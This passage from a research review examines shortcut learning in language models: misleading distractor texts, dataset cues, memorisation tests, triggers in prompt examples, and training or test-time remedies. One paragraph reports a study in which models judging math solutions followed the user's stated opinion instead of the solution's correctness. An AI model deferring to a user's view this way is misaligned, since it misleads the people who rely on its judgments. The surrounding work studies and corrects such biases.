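When researchers fine-tune a model on one dataset, they can count how many of the training questions a shortcut solves. Large language models usually answer without such fine-tuning. A user gives the model the passage and the question in a prompt, which may also include a few solved examples that show the model what to do without changing its parameters. A shortcut could come from pretraining, from instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good responses), or from the examples in the prompt. For most models, outsiders can't inspect the pretraining or instruction-tuning data. The model may also have seen the test passages before, with or without the questions.

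Each possibility predicts a different experimental result:

| Possible source | What an experiment would show |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | The error occurs without examples in the prompt, and the model already makes it before instruction tuning. |
| Instruction tuning | The error occurs without examples in the prompt, but only after instruction tuning. |
| Examples in the prompt | The error occurs when the examples contain the cue and goes away when they don't. |
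| Memory of the test | The model answers correctly without the passage, and does worse on new questions of the same kind. |

Three questions need separate answers: whether the old shortcuts still lower accuracy, whether reasoning before answering reduces the loss, and whether a failure comes from a learned shortcut or just a distraction. Shortcuts still lower the accuracy of fine-tuned models. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that widely used SQuAD models lose accuracy where known shortcuts fail. The evidence on prompted models is harder to interpret.

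### Misleading text and reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them, all from 2025. They presented each question in its usual form, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, or with a misleading text a language model had written for that question. They filtered out added texts that would help with the answer. The table shows four models' scores on MuSiQue and on MultihopRAG, another set of multi-step questions.

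| Model | MuSiQue, nothing added | Random document | Misleading text | MultihopRAG, nothing added | Random document | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 28.0 |

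On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 50 points with the misleading text but only 2 with a random document, so its failures must come from the added text's content rather than its length. On MultihopRAG, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 lost 29 points with a random document and only 7 with the misleading text. Word matching can't easily explain why an unrelated document does more harm than one written for the question, so this looks more like distraction.

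Even Gemini's failures may not come from word matching. If a misleading text states a rival answer as fact, the model has to choose between two conflicting claims, and it could choose the wrong one despite interpreting both correctly.

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from the smallest DeepSeek model in the study and compares harmonic means over 11 datasets, several of which are unrelated to reading. A harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest score, and this model scored 0.8 on one test of tool use. With ordinary averages of the same scores, the drop is 45%.

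### How much misleading text, and where

Many systems now search a collection of documents and put the results in the prompt, so a model may have to find one useful passage among hundreds. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) varied the share of misleading passages in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Their questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA.

Each prompt contained one passage with the answer. The "hard" distractors were Wikipedia passages that a search program retrieved for the question, excluding any in which a language model found the answer. The other distractors were random Wikipedia passages or a few filler sentences, such as "The grass is green", repeated over and over.

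The first few hard distractors caused most of the drop in performance. When Qwen2.5-7B answered Natural Questions with the longest prompts, replacing the first tenth of the filler with hard distractors caused 58% of the total drop, compared with the 10% expected from a steady decline. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B showed a similar pattern.

Gao and colleagues explain this by how a model divides its attention. Attention weights determine how much each part of the prompt contributes to the next word, and they always add up to one. If *p* is the share of hard distractors, the weight on the passage with the answer is approximately

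attention = 1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* + *c*).

Here *a* is the combined pull of the distractors if all of them are weak, *b* is their combined pull if all of them are hard, and *c* is the pull of the rest of the prompt, all relative to the pull of the answer passage. With the invented values *a* = 1, *b* = 50 and *c* = 0, the answer passage gets 50% of the attention when no distractors are hard, 14% when a tenth are hard, and 2% when all are hard. Making the first tenth hard therefore causes about three quarters of the total loss in attention.

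In the same example, a filter that removes half of the hard distractors from a prompt full of them raises attention only from 2% to 4%. This agrees with tests by Gao and colleagues, in which filtering helped mainly by shortening the prompt, and removing hard distractors brought large gains only when almost none remained. The formula describes only attention, and accuracy may fall at a different rate.

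In this explanation, a passage that resembles the question takes attention away from the passage that contains the answer. This can happen however the model learned to attend to such passages, so the explanation doesn't require a rule learned from a question-answering dataset. The result is similar to word matching, but its strength depends on how many passages resemble the question, and the model can still find the answer when there are few.

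Gao and colleagues put the passages in random order, so the position of the answer can't explain the decline. But Liu and colleagues (2024) found that position does matter in long prompts, where language models make good use of information at the beginning and end and neglect the middle. Ko and colleagues could create or prevent a position preference in BERT by controlling its training data. Outsiders can't control a large model's pretraining this way, so poor results in the middle could reflect a learned expectation about where important text appears, or just difficulty with long inputs. Measuring the effect in a retrieval system would require moving the same passage through the prompt while keeping everything else fixed.

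### Old shortcuts or ordinary distraction?

An earlier study aimed specifically at the shortcuts of fine-tuned models. Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023), in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, had GPT-4 edit 600 passages from SQuAD and NewsQA:

1. Add a sentence that answers a similar question with one major difference, much as Jia and Liang had done.
2. Write longer versions of this sentence.
3. Try it at the beginning and at the end of the passage.
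4. Insert words between the right answer and the nearest word that the passage shares with the question.
5. Rewrite the text around the answer using fewer words from the question.

GPT-4 produced several candidate edits, and the researchers kept those that misled GPT-3.5 the most. They then checked by hand that the original answer was still correct, which left 490 edited passages, a dataset they call ShortcutQA. The table shows F1 scores.

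| Model | SQuAD, original | SQuAD, edited | NewsQA, original | NewsQA, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.5 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4 | 87.4 | 69.8 | 65.6 | 54.4 |
| PaLM 2 | 91.5 | 76.7 | 56.8 | 50.5 |

GPT-4 scored 17.6 points lower on SQuAD when tested with edits it had written itself. Levy and colleagues then ran a control in which GPT-4 extended the passage without regard to the question and rephrased the sentence containing the answer. GPT-4's score fell to 79.2 in this control, so edits that used no knowledge of shortcuts caused nearly half of the loss.

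The other 9.4 points are better evidence that the old shortcuts still mattered in 2023. But unlike the other edits, the control edits were not selected for misleading GPT-3.5, and this may explain part of the difference. A similar selection explains part of the difference between AddSent and AddOneSent.

If GPT-4 matches words, its wrong answers should come from the added sentence. Levy and colleagues report that this happened in 16.7% of cases, but their wording leaves unclear whether that means all passages or only the errors. On the first reading, most of GPT-4's new errors came from the added sentence, while on the second only one in six did. They comment that the number is not very high, which fits the second reading better. If that reading is right, most of GPT-4's errors were unlike those of the 2017 models that Jia and Liang tested, which nearly always took their wrong answer from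 the added sentence.

Their definition of a shortcut doesn't settle the matter either, because any effective distraction meets it. Under this definition, a model is misled by a feature if it first answers correctly and then changes its answer after an edit to that feature that leaves the right answer the same.

### Why a test needs both halves of a pair

A test made up only of misleading questions has another weakness, because a model can pass it with the opposite habit of rejecting every sentence that resembles the question. Such a model would do well on ShortcutQA and badly on ordinary passages. Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned a similar model for inference, which almost never predicted implication.

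*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem with questions that ask for everyday advice and have no passage. Its best-known example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Most models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. The answer "drive" may reflect this requirement or just a general tendency to recommend driving. Asking about someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash separates the two explanations, because walking is then the better answer.

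For 100 such pairs, they computed

selectivity = p_A − p_R,

where p_A is how often a model chooses the more demanding action when a hidden requirement applies, and p_R how often it does so after a small edit has removed the requirement. A model that always chooses the demanding action scores 0, even though it gets every question of the usual kind right.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Selectivity |
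|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models in the study chose the demanding action too often when nothing required it, and this error was more common than overlooking a real requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the usual questions but fourth when scoring counted both halves of each pair. A prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on another set of questions with hidden requirements did not make the model more selective on the pairs.

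These results show that a better score on misleading questions can come from a new bias, and that even strong models of 2026 have such biases. They don't measure shortcuts in reading comprehension, but the same design would work for passages, as in the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues. A distractor test would need a matching version in which the sentence resembling the question contains the right answer.

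### Answering from the options

Large language models can also choose the right option without being given the question, as BERT sometimes did on RACE. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a toolkit that checks multiple-choice tests for flaws. To detect shortcuts, the toolkit uses the majority vote of three strong language models that are given only the options.

With the full question, models were much more accurate on items that could be answered from the options alone than on other items. But on the items that the toolkit classified as having shortcuts, accuracy was slightly lower than on the rest, so the shortcuts it found did not inflate the scores. The high accuracy on items that models can answer from the options may have another explanation, such as knowledge that helps both with and without the question. Accuracy from the options alone is therefore a poor measure of how many points models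 gain from shortcuts.

### Memory or cues in the dataset

A model that still answers correctly after important words are removed may remember the original example or use a cue in the remaining text. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to distinguish between these explanations, though their main task was inference between two sentences, not question answering.

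They tested eight large language models on MNLI and ANLI. MNLI is an older dataset in which the hypothesis alone often gives away the label. The makers of ANLI asked people to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, which leaves fewer such cues. The researchers removed all the nouns, or all the words of some other kind, and measured how much of its performance above chance a model kept:

*R* = 100 × (score after removal − chance) / (original score − chance).

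With three labels, chance is 33.3%. If a model drops from 90% to 70%, *R* is 36.7 / 56.7, or 65%.

Removing words also pushed some models toward giving almost every example the same label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI examples without nouns. When the researchers had a model's scores for each label, they corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score before choosing the highest. The correction raised DeepSeek's *R* on MNLI from 22% to 49%, so raw accuracy would have badly understated how well the model could still do the task.

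To test memory directly, they also made 368 new examples from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, and volunteers checked the labels. Of the 368 examples, 168 imitate the style of MNLI and 148 avoid its best-known cues. The table shows *R* in percent after all nouns are removed.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New, MNLI style | New, without cues |
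|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

The models kept this robustness on new examples that imitated MNLI, which is evidence against memory as the explanation for their MNLI results. They kept less of it when the cues were absent. This contrast is not unique to large language models. RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI kept 72% on that dataset, and a version trained on several inference datasets kept 24% on ANLI.

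Many of MNLI's cues are function words, especially negations such as "not" and "never". The most convincing result is that when only nouns and verbs remained, the seven models tested this way kept more of their performance on the new examples without cues (62% to 74%) than on those in MNLI's style (42% to 59%). If the MNLI-style examples were just easier in general, removing these words wouldn't reverse their advantage.

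Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also looked for signs that models had seen the datasets' text during pretraining. They searched a collection closely related to OLMo's public pretraining data and found text from 72% of the premises in ANLI's first part, but only 21% of those in MNLI. The ANLI part had more familiar source text but was less robust. Across four models, they made 80 comparisons between examples whose premises appeared in the collection and examples whose premises did not. Seven comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, compared with about four expected by chance.

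The evidence against memorization is good but incomplete. The search would miss paraphrased copies, and the other models' training data are not public. The new examples without cues also differ from the others in length, and most had a single human annotator. Still, all eight models show the same ordering.

In an experiment closer to reading comprehension, six models answered yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that provides passages of evidence with its questions. With the evidence removed, the models kept 64% to 89% of their performance above chance. The researchers found no useful cues in the wording of the questions when they tested it with a simple classifier, and no sign of memorization, so they attribute the remaining performance to biomedical knowledge. A model that succeeds without a passage has therefore not necessarily used a shortcut or seen the test before,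 and high scores on Wikipedia-based datasets such as SQuAD are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Does reasoning before answering help?

Lee and colleagues suggest that more reasoning can reduce accuracy. They sorted pairs of a question and an added text into five groups by how similar the two were in meaning. As similarity rose, the models wrote more reasoning and answered less accurately. Longer added texts did not lead to longer answers, so the extra reasoning came from the similarity.

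But a confusing text could cause both the extra reasoning and the errors. People also spend longer on the problems they get wrong, which doesn't mean they should think less. A better test would be to compare the same model's answers to the same questions with reasoning on and off, or with different limits on the length of its reasoning.

Lee and colleagues also let the models plan over several steps and use tools such as a search program and a calculator. This raised scores on clean questions, but with distractors present, the models did worse than when they only reasoned. The researchers attribute the worse results to models that relied too much on the tools' output and to early mistakes that carried over into later steps.

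Grok 4.7, which always reasons before it answers, can evidently use the cues too. On the new examples, it kept 50% of its performance in MNLI's style and 42% without cues, a gap about as large as GPT-4o's. Among the MNLI-style examples, it also lost 23 points less on those that a simple classifier could label from the hypothesis alone. Its ANLI result looks more favorable to reasoning, since it was the only model in the November 2026 study that kept nearly as much performance there as on MNLI. These figures come from one model and at most 400 examples per dataset, and there is no version of Grok 4.7 without reasoning to compare it with.

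Misleading text and dataset cues therefore still reduce the accuracy of reasoning models, but none of these results shows how much accuracy the models would lose without reasoning.

### Shortcuts in the prompt's own examples

The examples in a prompt are the easiest source of shortcuts to study, because the researcher who writes them controls everything the model learns from them. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 and OPT models four labeled reviews and had them classify another review as positive or negative. They added a meaningless trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the examples with one label, then added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label. The trigger should not affect a model that classifies reviews by their content.

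The table shows how many points of accuracy four sizes of OPT lost on three sets of reviews.

| Model | SST-2 | MR | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 21.8 | 17.5 | 49.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 27.4 | 17.4 | 58.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 23.6 | 20.1 | 49.2 |
| OPT-13B | 33.7 | 31.2 | 34.6 |

This is clearer evidence of a learned shortcut than most distractor tests provide. The trigger had little effect when it appeared only in the examples or only in the test reviews. It caused large losses only when it appeared in both, so the models must have learned the link between trigger and label from the prompt. Even one example containing the trigger, out of eight, was enough. The effect was strongest when the trigger was at the end of the text and weakest when its position varied.

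Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. The largest model fits this pattern on SST-2 and MR, but on CR it lost the least accuracy. The smallest version of GPT-2 lost almost no accuracy to a single trigger word, but its accuracy was already close to chance. These models are old and were not instruction-tuned, so the trend may not continue in newer ones.

In reading comprehension, the obvious risk would be a prompt whose solved examples all have the answer in the first sentence. The experiment makes it plausible that a model would learn to take its answer from there, but it mainly tested classification. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning (2024)* surveys research on such shortcuts.

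### Removing shortcuts during training or at test time

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on three open models. Prompting adds instructions for using the supplied text. Fine-tuning trains the model on questions with distractors. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, and Lee and colleagues' version also rewards the model for quoting or paraphrasing the helpful information before it answers. The table shows scores on MuSiQue with misleading text added.

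| Model | No remedy | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.5 | 22.0 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.1 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5 | 52.5 | 22.9 | 50.3 | 51.9 |

Rewarding evidence worked best on average across all 11 datasets, but it has yet to show an advantage for multi-step reading, which MuSiQue tests. On that dataset, it did worse than rewarding answers alone for two of the three models, and no better than simple prompting for either Qwen model. Fine-tuning lowered every score in the table. The researchers blame forgetting, meaning the new training damaged abilities the models already had.

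Some methods leave the model unchanged and work at test time. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) create a version of the input for each value of the shortcut and average the model's predictions. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a math solution is correct, and the shortcut is the user's stated opinion. For example, the model might give the solution a 0.9 probability of being correct when the user thinks it is right, 0.5 when the user is unsure and 0.1 when the user thinks it is wrong. The average is 0.5 whichever opinion the user gave, so the opinion no longer affects the verdict.

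They tested six open models with up to 12 billion parameters on data where the user's opinion was misleading. Without fine-tuning, the models ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one only 11% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging raised this to 61%. The models had learned to follow the user's opinion before the experiment, so this shortcut also came from pretraining or instruction tuning. On the other task, telling attorneys from paralegals without relying on gender, the gain was small, from 76% to 79%.

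The method needs a known shortcut and a way to change it without changing anything else. The order of answer options is easy to change this way, and earlier work already averages over different orders. Something similar might work for the order of retrieved passages. Word matching is much harder to remove, because changing how closely a passage resembles the question requires rewriting the passage, which may change what it says.

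If a shortcut is remedied during training, users do not need to know about it. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give less weight to training examples whose gradients disagree with the gradient from a separate validation set, or whose gradients come mostly from the final answer instead of the reasoning steps. Every validation example must follow the true rule, so someone must first collect data in which the shortcut offers no advantage.

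Their procedure also removes part of the gradient from suspect examples, using a formula that looks questionable. If an example's gradient has a cosine similarity below 0.3 with the validation gradient, the procedure removes its component along the validation gradient. When the similarity is 0.2, this component is the part that would have improved the validation score. Cao and colleagues report better robustness, but they tested a transformer with 3.2 million parameters on three artificial tasks, such as deciding whether two numbers add up to at least 10. BERT is more than 30 times as large, so these experiments provide little evidence about shortcuts in large language models.
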